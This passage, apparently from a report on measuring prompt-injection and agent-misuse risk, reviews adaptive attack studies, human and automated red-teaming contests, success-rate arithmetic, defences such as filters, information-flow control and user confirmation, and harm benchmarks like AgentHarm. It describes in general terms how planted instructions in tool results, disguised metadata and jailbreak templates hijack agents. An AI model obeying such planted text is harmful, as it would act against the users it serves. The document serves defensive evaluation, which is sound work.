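The choice of cases also limits what can be concluded from the study. The search used 80 AgentDojo cases from the office, travel and Slack settings. Nasr and colleagues left out banking, the setting closest to the invoice assistant, because they considered it less realistic for today's agents. They also skipped defences such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack could not succeed against them in most of the chosen cases. The 12 failures are therefore weak evidence about such designs, which do restrict what the agent can do for its user.

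### The human contest

For the human attacks, Nasr and colleagues held an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge paired a user's task with an attacker's goal in AgentDojo. Contestants entered text for the untrusted part of a tool result, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked, and tried again. They earned more points for shorter attacks. They did not know which model they faced or whether a defence was running, so they knew less than an attacker is assumed to know under Kerckhoffs's principle.

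Nasr and colleagues report that contestants beat every challenge, with 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. An automated search attempted 29 of the same scenarios and broke 69% of them with up to 800 queries per scenario. The contestants collectively broke all 29.

This comparison favors the humans, because Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as broken if any contestant succeeded. Several hundred people might have tried each scenario, whereas the search ran only once. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two broke fewer than the search did.

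The contest also produced much lower figures from the same kind of data. In the MELON challenge, 0.4% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning on succeeded, compared with 11.1% when MELON was off. Across all models in that challenge, success rates with MELON on ranged from 0% to 2.4%. A vendor could truthfully advertise that 99.6% of attacks on this version of Gemini failed with MELON on, though 88.9% failed without it, and a critic could reply, also truthfully, that contestants still got past MELON.

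### Automated attackers in 2026

In studies from 2026, language models do much of the attacking. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured what such an attacker gains from repeated attempts. They built 21 scenarios in which an attacking model has up to 15 rounds to get a target model to leak a secret, approve something it shouldn't or break some other rule. The target starts each round in a fresh session, while the attacker keeps its notes from earlier rounds. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, for 945 contests in total.

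Jain and colleagues found success rates of 0% against Opus, 0% against GPT-5.4 and 1.0% against Gemini after the first round. After 15 rounds, the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and they were still rising. The targets only wrote text and had no working tools, so these rates don't measure how often attacks actually stole money or deleted files.

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single attacker with 16 agents in eight teams. Each agent can test up to 20 candidate texts on the target, or up to 320 in all. The agents post notes on a shared board and can look up the best candidates the others have found.

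The study deliberately gives the attacker harmless goals. In one scenario, the user books a tutoring session, and the planted text tries to make the agent record vital signs in a health tracker. Kurakin and colleagues wanted to test whether a model follows instructions that appear in the wrong place, such as a tool result. If the goal were harmful, a model could pass by recognising the harm, even if it would otherwise follow those instructions.

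Attack success depended heavily on the strength of the attacking model, so a perfect score against an older attacker may only mean that the attacker was weak. When one of Google's smaller Flash models ran the swarm, Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 tests in nearly all of the 100 scenarios. When Gemini 4 Argon ran the swarm, it broke 13 of them. Hofer and colleagues found a similar pattern with universal attacks on GPT-5, which succeeded 0.4% of the time when GPT-5 Mini wrote them and 4.7% when GPT-5 did.

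A low success rate may also mean that the attacker model refused to write injections, as some commercial models do because of their safety training. In tests by Hofer and colleagues, GPT-5 Mini sometimes wrote a well-formed injection that warned the target that the injection was malicious. Before they adjusted the set-up, about 47% of the final outputs they analysed were empty or contained a refusal. If a paper doesn't report such refusals, readers can't tell how much of a low success rate is due to the target.

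Attackers also do better when they can read the target's written reasoning. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as both attacker and target, the target resisted attack in 73% of scenarios when the attacker couldn't read that reasoning and in 61% when it could. "Text only" can therefore describe an attacker that sees the target's reasoning or one that doesn't.

### The Gray Swan contest

Gray Swan, the security company behind the test in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, has also run a public contest. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, with $40,000 in prizes. The scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer screen. In most scenarios, an attacker had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer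 to the user.

Success rates ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The co-authors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which each had a model in the contest. But the organisers hid the models' names from contestants and shuffled the models' order, so contestants are unlikely to have favoured any company.

The contest rules distinguished attempts from submissions. Contestants could try a text, see how the agent responded and submit it for judging only if it looked promising. The contest had 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes, for a success rate of 3.2% per attempt or 12.8% per submission. Dziemian and colleagues use the rate per attempt, which is about a quarter of the rate per submission.

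They call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn, because their attackers saw the entire conversation in advance and knew exactly which tool call to aim for. A stranger who sends the agent a malicious invoice would know neither. "Upper bound" fits the attackers' access better than their skill, though. The rates average over beginners and experts, and a few skilled contestants had a disproportionate influence on the results, so an expert with the same access could easily have a higher rate per attempt than the contest average.

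### The arithmetic of attempts

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 92% |
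| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99% |

An attacker who can try a hundred times will probably succeed with an attack that works one time in a hundred, so a low success rate is not reassuring by itself. This reasoning assumes that the attempts are independent, which is often false.

The formula assumes every scenario is equally vulnerable. Suppose instead that an attack always works in 1% of scenarios and never works in the other 99%. The average success rate per attempt is still 1%, but after 100 attempts on each scenario the attacker has broken only the same 1% of scenarios as after the first. Readers can't distinguish this case from the one in the table if a benchmark reports only the average.

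Most real cases are probably somewhere between the two. If an attack has a 2% chance per attempt in half of the scenarios and never works in the other half, the average is again 1%, and 100 attempts break about 43% of scenarios. In general, if scenario *i* has success rate *p_i*, the expected share of scenarios broken after *k* attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − *p_i*)^*k*. For a given average rate, this share is highest when all scenarios have the same rate, so the simple formula gives the worst case as long as the attacker doesn't improve.

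The Gray Swan results for Claude Opus 4.5 show how large the difference can be. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario, and 0.5% succeeded. If all the scenarios had been equally weak and received the same number of attempts, the formula predicts that contestants would have succeeded at least once in about 80% of them, or 30 scenarios, but they did so in only 13. Contestants could choose their scenarios, so some of the gap may come from uneven effort, but Opus also seems to have had a few weak spots that people exploited repeatedly.

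Hofer and colleagues found the same kind of clustering on GPT-5. Single-task attacks had a success rate of 4.5%, and universal attacks 4.7%. Over four separate searches, however, single-task attacks succeeded at least once on about 14% of task pairs, compared with 30% for universal attacks. The success rates alone would therefore make the two types of attack look equally dangerous.

Learning has the opposite effect. Jain and colleagues ran a control on three scenarios, in which an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the target's responses won 13 of 36 contests. An attacker that also had 15 attempts but couldn't see that history won none. The control was needed because their other results don't prove by themselves that the attacker learns. Even without learning, 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would give a 14% chance of at least one success.

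Attackers can also carry what they learn from one scenario to the next. Kurakin and colleagues had their strongest swarm attack Gemini 3.8 Flash, starting with an empty collection of attack strategies. The target withstood 150 tests in 35% of scenarios when the collection stayed empty, and in 5% when the swarm could add strategies that had worked in earlier scenarios. The nominal budget per scenario was the same in both cases, but in the second the attacker also used what it had learned from earlier scenarios.

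The target's memory also matters. In another experiment by Jain and colleagues, attackers won 31 of 54 contests when the target started fresh each time and 17 of 54 when it remembered the earlier rounds. An email assistant that handles each invoice in a new session gives an attacker the easier condition.

### Success by number of attempts in a developer's report

AI developers usually publish a safety document, often called a system card, with each major model. A single prompt injection success rate in one of these documents can mean very different things. Kurakin and colleagues, citing Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, say that attacks carried over from the Gray Swan contest succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. Those attacks are static because contestants wrote them for other models. Kurakin and colleagues instead count attempts in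 their own technical report.

They measure the attack resistance rate after *k* attempts, which is the share of scenarios in which none of the first *k* attempts succeeded. The table shows 100% minus this rate, or the share of scenarios the attacker broke, when Gemini 4 Argon ran the swarm.

| Target | Broken within 150 attempts | Broken within the full budget of up to 320 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
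| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon is clearly the most robust of these models, yet roughly doubling the budget raised the share of scenarios in which it was broken from 13% to 34%. If the success rate per attempt had stayed constant, the share would have risen to only about 26%. The swarm may have been learning, but with only 100 scenarios the excess could also be luck. The larger budget made almost no difference for the weakest models, because the swarm had already broken them in nearly every scenario.

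This layout is much better than a single percentage because readers can see who the attacker is, what their budget is and whether the results have levelled off. A system card with the same information for one, ten and a hundred attempts would remove most of the ambiguity in a bare success rate.

The 34% does not measure a stranger's chance of hijacking a product that runs on Gemini, because the swarm's goals were harmless and Kurakin and colleagues had turned off the defences that Google runs outside the model. In a smaller test, they attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's commercial service with those defences on, using GLM-5.3 as the attacker and 25 attempts per scenario. They succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios (7.5%). That is far below 97%, but the attacker, number of attempts, goals and defences all changed at once, so the gap can't be attributed to the defences alone.

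### The strongest attacker or a likely one

Researchers were arguing about threat models that give attackers too much power before AI agents were common. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) drew on three real-world case studies and a review of recent papers from the top security conferences. It argued that academics were publishing powerful attack algorithms while actual attackers used simple tactics to get past machine-learning systems, and that security practitioners had therefore not prioritised defences against the academic attacks. It called for precise threat models that take costs into account.

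Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues took up the same complaint in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). They compared the assumptions behind the six most studied attacks with how people use AI. They point out, for example, that papers often study a model in isolation, when in practice it is part of a larger system.

Researchers in other areas of security still make this complaint. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intrusions, describes gradient attacks as a powerful research tool with little practical relevance, because a real intruder can't see the detector's gradients and has no ready way to query it. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues' observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker ever using gradients to evade such a system.

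Apruzzese and colleagues may be right that real attackers don't compute gradients, but *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) offers a partial reply: an attacker without gradients could follow much the same strategy by trying random changes and keeping the best one. This reply is stronger for prompt injection. Random choices did at least as well as gradients in the test by Hofer and colleagues, so attackers have little need to compute gradients against an AI agent.

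Their point about cost is harder to dismiss. Nasr and colleagues decline to count the expense of a day on a computing cluster as protection. But that expense may well lead a thief who wants a few hundred dollars from a small firm to choose an easier target. A 95% success rate for an attacker with a large budget is almost no help in predicting how many thieves will try the attack.

Much of the disagreement goes away once each side says whether it is claiming robustness or estimating risk. A claim that a defence is robust covers every attacker within the threat model, so one successful attacker refutes it, and only the strongest available attacker tests it seriously. Even then, as Nasr and colleagues point out, a failed attack shows only that nobody has broken the defence yet. A risk estimate describes what will probably happen to a particular firm, which depends on how many people will attack,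 what they know, how often they will try and how much they can take. It is therefore a mistake for a vendor to present a 1% success rate for static attacks as proof of robustness, or for a critic to present a 95% success rate for adaptive attacks as a forecast.

The likely attacker is also getting stronger. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search by Nasr and colleagues needed a median of 13 queries to find its first working attack with no added defence, and 14 with Spotlighting. These counts assume that the attacker can see how the agent responds, which a stranger usually can't do with somebody else's assistant. But a stranger who subscribes to the same product can see the responses on their own copy, and an ordinary customer can easily send 14 queries.

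## Which defences are in place during the test

When Nasr and colleagues bypassed Spotlighting, they attacked a model with some extra text in its prompt. An invoice assistant that a firm buys has other components around the model, such as a payment tool that might reject a transfer to an unknown account even after the model has requested it. Papers use "the system" for both the model alone and the whole product, but the same attack can succeed against one and fail against the other.

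### Four objects called "the system"

| What the test attacks | What it can stop | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The bare model | Planted text that the model ignores because of its general training | That this training carries over to the attack at hand |
| The model with a protective prompt or extra training | Planted text that the model recognises as out of place | That the model follows its protective instructions rather than the attacker's |
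| The model behind detectors | Inputs that resemble known attacks, or outputs that contain known secrets | That attacks look different from ordinary content |
| The full product, with permissions, user confirmation, a sandbox and network limits | Actions outside the limits, whatever the model asks for | That somebody set the limits correctly and that the user's work fits inside them |

A developer comparing models has good reason to test them without other defences, which could hide the differences between the models. But a firm choosing an assistant needs results for the product in the configuration it will use.

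The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, separates probabilistic controls from deterministic ones. A classifier that flags suspicious text is probabilistic because it lowers the attacker's success rate but can miss an attack. A network rule that blocks every address outside a fixed list is deterministic, since the wording of an email can't change what the rule blocks. The brief notes that an injection with little effect in a tightly sandboxed agent (confined to an isolated environment) could cause data theft in an agent with broad access to files and stored passwords.

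But a sandbox does not prevent a fraudulent payment through a tool the agent is supposed to use. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take. The invoice assistant can log in to the firm's bank without being authorised to pay a stranger. Some products also let users set the permissions, so two customers may be running the same model with very different defences.

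### The same attacks in a different harness

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how much the harness matters. Their benchmark has 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs and setting up software, and 56 attacks planted in files, settings and terminal output. Most experiments used Mini-SWE-Agent, a research harness that lets the model run one shell command per turn in an isolated container. Across 19 models without added defences, a language model classified an average of 19.6% of runs as compromised.

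Attacks that had worked in Mini-SWE-Agent were then replayed, with the same model and task, in the coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic) and Codex CLI (OpenAI). Only 102 of 456 (22.4%) worked again.

| Harness | Model | Success rate in Mini-SWE-Agent | Successful attacks replayed | Worked again | User's task completed in the replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.5% | 25 | 28.0% | 56.0% |
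| Claude Code | GPT-4o mini | 46.5% | 122 | 18.9% | 20.5% |
| Claude Code | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 53.0% | 98 | 35.7% | 62.2% |
| Codex CLI | GPT-4o mini | 46.5% | 118 | 21.2% | 13.6% |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5 Nano | 11.6% | 43 | 9.3% | 46.5% |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5.4 | 15.0% | 50 | 16.0% | 56.0% |

The 22.4% figure is the share of attacks successful in Mini-SWE-Agent that also worked in these products, not the success rate for all attacks. With GPT-4o mini, 46.5% of attacks succeeded in Mini-SWE-Agent, and 18.9% of those also succeeded in Claude Code, which is about 9% of all attacks. That 9% leaves out any attack that failed in Mini-SWE-Agent but would have worked in Claude Code.

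The drop may also overstate how much protection the product harnesses provide. Some of the original attacks probably succeeded by luck and would have failed on a second try in any harness. GPT-4o mini completed few of the users' tasks in either product, so some attacks may have failed because the agent wasn't getting much done. Nguyen and colleagues treat their absolute rates as specific to Mini-SWE-Agent and warn that model rankings may not carry over either. The same rough multiplication leaves the models in their original order within each product, so it gives no evidence that the rankings change.

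They also compared defences on 20 attacks and up to ten of the most vulnerable tasks, where attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time with no defence. A protective prompt worked best, cutting the rate to 14.3%. It put the user's task in brackets, told the model to follow nothing else and repeated this after every tool result. Labelled markers around each tool result cut the rate to 25.7%. Two external guard models, Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, left it at about 44%. Both are chat-safety classifiers, and an instruction in a configuration file doesn't look much like a harmful chat message.

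None of these attacks adapted to the defence. In another part of the study, the training-based defence Meta-SecAlign cut the attack success rate on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 29.6% to 7.8%. By contrast, the adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues broke a model of that family in 96% of cases.

### A simple firewall and four benchmarks

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, put a second language model between the agent and its tools. This "Sanitizer" receives the user's request and each tool result, and removes anything that looks like an injection by rewriting the result before the agent sees it. A "Minimizer" removes unnecessary private data from what the agent sends to its tools.

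The abstract claims perfect security on four public benchmarks, but the results with GPT-4o are slightly messier.

| Benchmark | Attack success with no defence | With the Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.7% | 0% |
| τ-bench, with added data-theft attacks | 56.1% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, basic attacks | 8.3% | 0.3% |
| Agent Security Bench | 68.8% | 16.3% |

Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute the 16.3% to Agent Security Bench's scoring, which counts any use of an attacker's tool as a success even when the tool does something harmless. This is plausible, because most of the vulnerability measured in the undefended agent came from another feature of the test. The benchmark forces the attacker's tools into the short list the agent works from. When the team let the undefended agent pick its own tools, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3%.

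They conclude that the benchmarks are too weak to show that a simple firewall has solved prompt injection, because the attacks are old and easy to spot. To demonstrate this, they attacked the Sanitizer in AgentDojo's Slack setting in three stages: the standard attack, then planted text disguised as trustworthy metadata, then a language model that used information about the defence to revise its attempts. The attack success rate rose from 0% to 30%. Against PromptArmor, a rival filter with a published attack success rate of 0.47% on AgentDojo, it reached 75.5%.

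### Nine configurations and one narrow goal

In a test from April 2026, Deep, Emmons and colleagues put three secrets, including a login token, into the system prompt of a Gemini 2.5 Pro chatbot with its safety filters off (*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*). An automated attacker, posing as a user, sent ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds.

Five defences failed: input screening in round 39, security rules in the prompt in round 49, markers around user input in round 84, ranked instructions in round 247, and rules at both ends of the prompt in round 277. The two configurations with an output filter, which blocks any reply containing pieces of the system prompt, never leaked. Deep and colleagues conclude that application code must enforce security because the model can't be trusted to protect itself.

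That is a sensible principle, but this experiment is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The filter searches replies for exact pieces of the system prompt, and the scoring program also counts only exact matches as leaks. If the model spelled out the token letter by letter or encoded it, the filter would miss the leak and the scoring program would not count it, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. The perfect record therefore shows that the filter blocks exact copies, but the secrets could still have leaked in another form.

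The claim that only output filtering prevented leaks also depends on what counts as a leak. A configuration with every defence except the output filter leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks. The worst of these leaks scored 0.10, and a single complete secret scores 0.30, so none of the 23 contained a whole secret. Most of the co-authors work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends its product.

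The goal was also narrow. The chatbot had no tools, there was no indirect injection, and a secret is a short string that a program can search for. A fraudulent payment contains no forbidden string, so the nearest equivalent for the invoice assistant is a rule that checks each account number against the firm's supplier records. That rule works only if the records are correct.

### Information-flow control

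Some designs limit what an agent can do even if planted text fools its model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, CaMeL turns the user's request into a small program, and a custom interpreter tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces rules about its use. Microsoft's FIDES applies the same idea to an agent that still plans one step at a time. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES in detail.

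FIDES attaches two labels to every piece of data. One records whether the data is trusted, and anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted. The other lists who may read it. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, then only B and C may read a summary of both:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels. One possible rule blocks consequential actions, such as payments, if untrusted data influenced them. Another blocks a message unless every recipient is allowed to read its contents.

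With these rules alone, an agent could do very little after opening its first email, because everything it did next would count as untrusted. FIDES gets around this by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work. Say the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create the event:

1. The agent fetches the emails, and FIDES stores their text in a variable. The planning model sees only the variable's name.
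2. An isolated model with no tools reads the text and answers one question, whether there is a meeting request. FIDES restricts the answer to yes or no.
3. The planning model sees the answer. If it is yes, the isolated model extracts the date, time and guests into a second variable.
4. The planning model calls the calendar tool with that second variable, still without having read the emails.

A malicious email could cause a false yes or put the wrong guests in the event. It couldn't make the planning model forward the inbox to a stranger, because that model never reads the email.

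Costa and colleagues prove a guarantee called explicit secrecy, which means that for any given sequence of actions, confidential data cannot directly affect what an outsider sees. An outsider may still learn something from which actions the agent takes, or from their timing. The protection against hijacking comes from the trust labels. It requires that the labels are correct, that the rules cover every dangerous tool, and that the user's request, system prompt and tool descriptions are trustworthy. A malicious tool maker is therefore outside the threat model, and the defence does not stop an attack sent by a colleague whose mail carries a trusted label.

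In the AgentDojo tests, the labels were almost ideal. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a real firm has no list of the fields attackers will use. A basic agent with GPT-4o allowed 152 successful injections, FIDES without its rules allowed 21, and FIDES with its rules allowed none. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with its rules, but Costa and colleagues excluded them after checking by hand. Their exclusions include cases where planted text changed what the agent wrote but not what it did.

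With no attack under way, the basic agent completed an average of 84% of users' tasks across the four settings, while FIDES with its rules completed 50%. A basic agent under similar rules completed 42%, so hiding the text recovered some of the loss. In many of the lost tasks, the next step depends on the content of untrusted text. In banking, for example, users often ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks the resulting payment by design. Better models complete more tasks. With OpenAI's o1, completion in the travel setting rose from 41% to 68%.

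Researchers may list such a design in a results table without having tested the original. Nguyen and colleagues added a "CaMeL-style" check on shell commands to their agent and found no measurable reduction in attacks. They had not ported CaMeL's interpreter or its isolated model, and they limit their conclusion to their own version.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Few firms will rebuild their agents around data labels. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler rule for deciding what an agent may do unsupervised. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

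- [A] It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must supervise the agent. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but also covers payment fraud, because a payment changes state and a payment system is sensitive.

Meta's example is an email assistant that a spam message could turn against its user. The developer can remove untrusted input [A] by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, remove access to private data [B] by keeping it away from real data, or restrict external communication [C] by letting it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent's configuration may also change during a session. For instance, an agent could browse the web first, then lose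 its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal files.

This is a design rule, and Meta reports no attack success rate for it. Meta also says that it doesn't cover less serious results of injection, such as misinformation in an answer. A wrong account number in a bookkeeper's list of invoices is misinformation of this sort, and paying into that account by hand is expensive. Instructions planted in the agent's memory are also a problem, because people might not count them under [A] in the next session.

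### User confirmation

The Rule of Two often leads to asking the user for approval, and how much protection that gives is disputed. Approval works best when the user can see that something is wrong. A bookkeeper who asked for a list of invoices will probably refuse to approve a payment to an unknown company. If the request shows the right supplier but the wrong account number, the bookkeeper has to check the number against a known correct one, which is impossible if the screen shows only a name and an amount.

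People also stop reading warnings and approval prompts. Meta notes that a compliant design can fail when a user blindly confirms a warning. Costa and colleagues mention confirmation fatigue and the risk that an attacker talks the user into approving. The Frontier Model Forum still calls human oversight a core safeguard, but asks whether prompts that users click through create an "illusion of oversight". It adds that reviewing every output is impractical when many agents work in parallel.

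Testers have to decide how often the simulated user approves an attack. Suppose that 30% of attacks reach the approval screen and that users approve a share *q* of them. The success rate is then 30% × *q*. A vendor who counts every attack that reaches the screen as blocked assumes that *q* is 0, and a researcher who switches approval off in effect assumes that it is 1. Neither assumption fits a tired bookkeeper with 60 invoices to process, and *q* probably rises with the number of harmless requests the bookkeeper has already approved that day.

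### False alarms and lost work

An agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of 0%. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a standard injection detector on τ-bench, it stopped every attack, but the agent's task completion without attacks fell from 51.7% to 6.9%. They recommend that every benchmark report task completion without attacks, task completion under attack, and attack success. InjecAgent does not measure task completion.

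Researchers need to count false alarms separately. Suppose a firm receives 2,000 invoices a year, one of them malicious, and its detector wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The bookkeeper gets about 20 false alarms and at most one real one, and may well have stopped reading the alerts by the time the real one arrives.

The count depends on what qualifies as a false alarm. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *AgentDrift*, a collection of synthetic agent records, treat an alarm as false if the agent saw the injection and ignored it, because stopping such a run interrupts legitimate work. A security team might prefer to know about the attempt. The collection also includes harmless content that resembles an attack, and the language model they used to check the labels misclassified it. They cite another benchmark, AgentDyn, for the observation that a defence can score well on fixed tests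 by ignoring every third-party instruction, although most are harmless and useful, such as an invoice's request to quote a reference number with the payment.

A defence can reduce task completion even when it has no reported false alarms. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report none for the Sanitizer, yet task completion on AgentDojo without attacks fell from 83% to 74%. They examined nine tasks on which the agent repeatedly did worse and traced seven to mistakes by the agent. In the other two, the Sanitizer had removed text the agent needed.

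### The invoice assistant's defences

A full description of the invoice assistant might list these settings.

| Layer | Setting | An attack that can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The model should treat mail as information | Wording that the model follows anyway |
| Detector | Scans every message and attachment | An ordinary-looking invoice with a false total |
| Payment tool | Pays only accounts in the supplier records, up to $5,000 | A colleague's false entry in those records |
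| Approval | Shows the payee, account number, amount and last payment | A plausible overcharge on a busy day |
| Network | Sends mail only to the firm and its known suppliers | Payment details that the payment tool's maker receives anyway |

In the stranger's snapshot, a payment call to the stranger's account scores 1, but the tool would reject it under these settings. The attack therefore succeeds against the model but fails against the product. The paper company is more likely to be paid, because its account is already in the records and an inflated total of $4,800 needs only the bookkeeper's approval.

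## When the user is the attacker

The invoice assistant's approval screen is no use when the bookkeeper is sending fake invoices to 300 other companies. The detector flags planted instructions, and this attack has none. The network rule would block mail to most of those companies, but the bookkeeper can use another agent at home that has no such rule.

Misuse therefore needs its own threat model. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides the field into threats to agents and the use of agents to attack or defend other systems. The victims of misuse are outside the agent's system, so their main protections are the developer's safeguards and their own security.

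### The parts of a misuse threat model

Unlike an outsider who hides instructions in an invoice, a malicious user writes the request directly, reads every reply and can try again. How the attacker reaches the agent therefore hardly matters, but several other factors do.

The user's skill and resources matter because agents make mistakes. An experienced hacker can spot a wrong answer and work around it, while a beginner may not notice it.

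A study should also state which safeguards were on. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, run classifiers on the traffic and ban accounts. Researchers who want to know what a model can do often turn some of these safeguards off, and their results then apply to a user who has already got past them.

Testers also differ in how much effort they put into elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, limits each attempt at its shorter hacking tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), this limit leads to underestimates of what the models can do. Without it, they succeed so often that AISI can't estimate how long a task they can handle.

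The remaining parts are whether anyone defends the target, and what the user could have done without the agent.

### Uplift

Uplift is how much more a malicious user achieves with the agent than with the best alternative. Researchers can express it as a difference between two success rates:

uplift = (success rate with the agent) − (success rate with the best alternative)

When the user would probably succeed either way, a more informative measure is the time the job takes without the agent divided by the time it takes with the agent.

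The bookkeeper's fraud might produce these invented figures.

| Task | Success with the agent | Success with the best alternative | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a convincing fake invoice | 95% | 93% | 2 points |
| Break into a supplier's mail system | 12% | 2% | 10 points |

The agent adds almost nothing to the chance that the fake invoice succeeds, because the bookkeeper already has a word processor and plenty of real invoices to copy. A paper that reported only the first column would make the fake invoice look like the bigger danger. The agent may still save time. If 300 invoices take two hours with the agent and ten by hand, the ratio is 5, which matters to someone who plans to do this every week.

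The result also depends on what counts as the best alternative. Comparing a model with a search engine measures what AI adds, while comparing it with another AI model that anyone can download measures what that particular model adds, which may be much less. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model AISI had tested, four to seven months behind the leading closed models. Safeguards barely hindered the testing. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, AISI asked again. A long simulated attack cost about $85 to run on Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek did not get as far. The uplift from a closed model can therefore shrink within months of its release, even if the model itself does not change.

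### Compliance with harmful requests

The simplest way to study misuse is to ask an agent to do something harmful and see whether it does. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) presents 110 such tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime, and expands them to 440 by varying the amount of detail and adding hints. In one task, the user asks the agent to find a forger and order a fake passport. The tools are simulated, so the agent can't place a real order.

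Andriushchenko and colleagues use a harm score to measure how much of each harmful task the agent completes, with partial credit, and record refusals separately. They also pair each harmful task with a similar harmless one, such as reporting a lost passport to a consulate, to measure how competent the agent is when it has no reason to refuse.

| Model | Harm score, direct request | Refusals, direct request | Harm score, with a jailbreak | Refusals, with a jailbreak |
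|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 48.9% | 72.7% | 13.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 85.2% | 68.7% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7% | 78.5% | 56.1% | 3.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2% | 1.1% | 80.5% | 0.0% |

These models date from 2024, so their scores are poor evidence about current models, but the test design is less dated. The test used a single jailbreak template, originally written for chatbots, and allowed one attempt per task. Some jailbreaks make a model compliant but incoherent, which makes it less useful to a criminal, but this one did not. On the tasks it did not refuse, the jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9%, compared with 82% on the harmless versions.

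Adding instructions to refuse harmful requests cut GPT-4o's score under the jailbreak from 72.7% to 9.5%, but barely changed Mistral Large 2's. Andriushchenko and colleagues had tuned their jailbreak template without those instructions and think a better template might get past them. The 9.5% therefore reflects a static attack and may understate how well an attacker who adapted to the instructions would do.

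AgentHarm does not measure uplift. Someone who can ask an agent for a fake passport could also contact the forger directly, and Andriushchenko and colleagues state that their tasks are relatively easy and only proxies for harm. The requests are also openly malicious, whereas a real criminal has good reason to disguise them. A high refusal rate on AgentHarm could therefore overstate how well a model's safeguards work.

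### "The Last Ones", an undefended network

AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, test what an agent can accomplish when it attempts an attack. "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, ending in control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with access to the network, so the range does not test whether it can break in.

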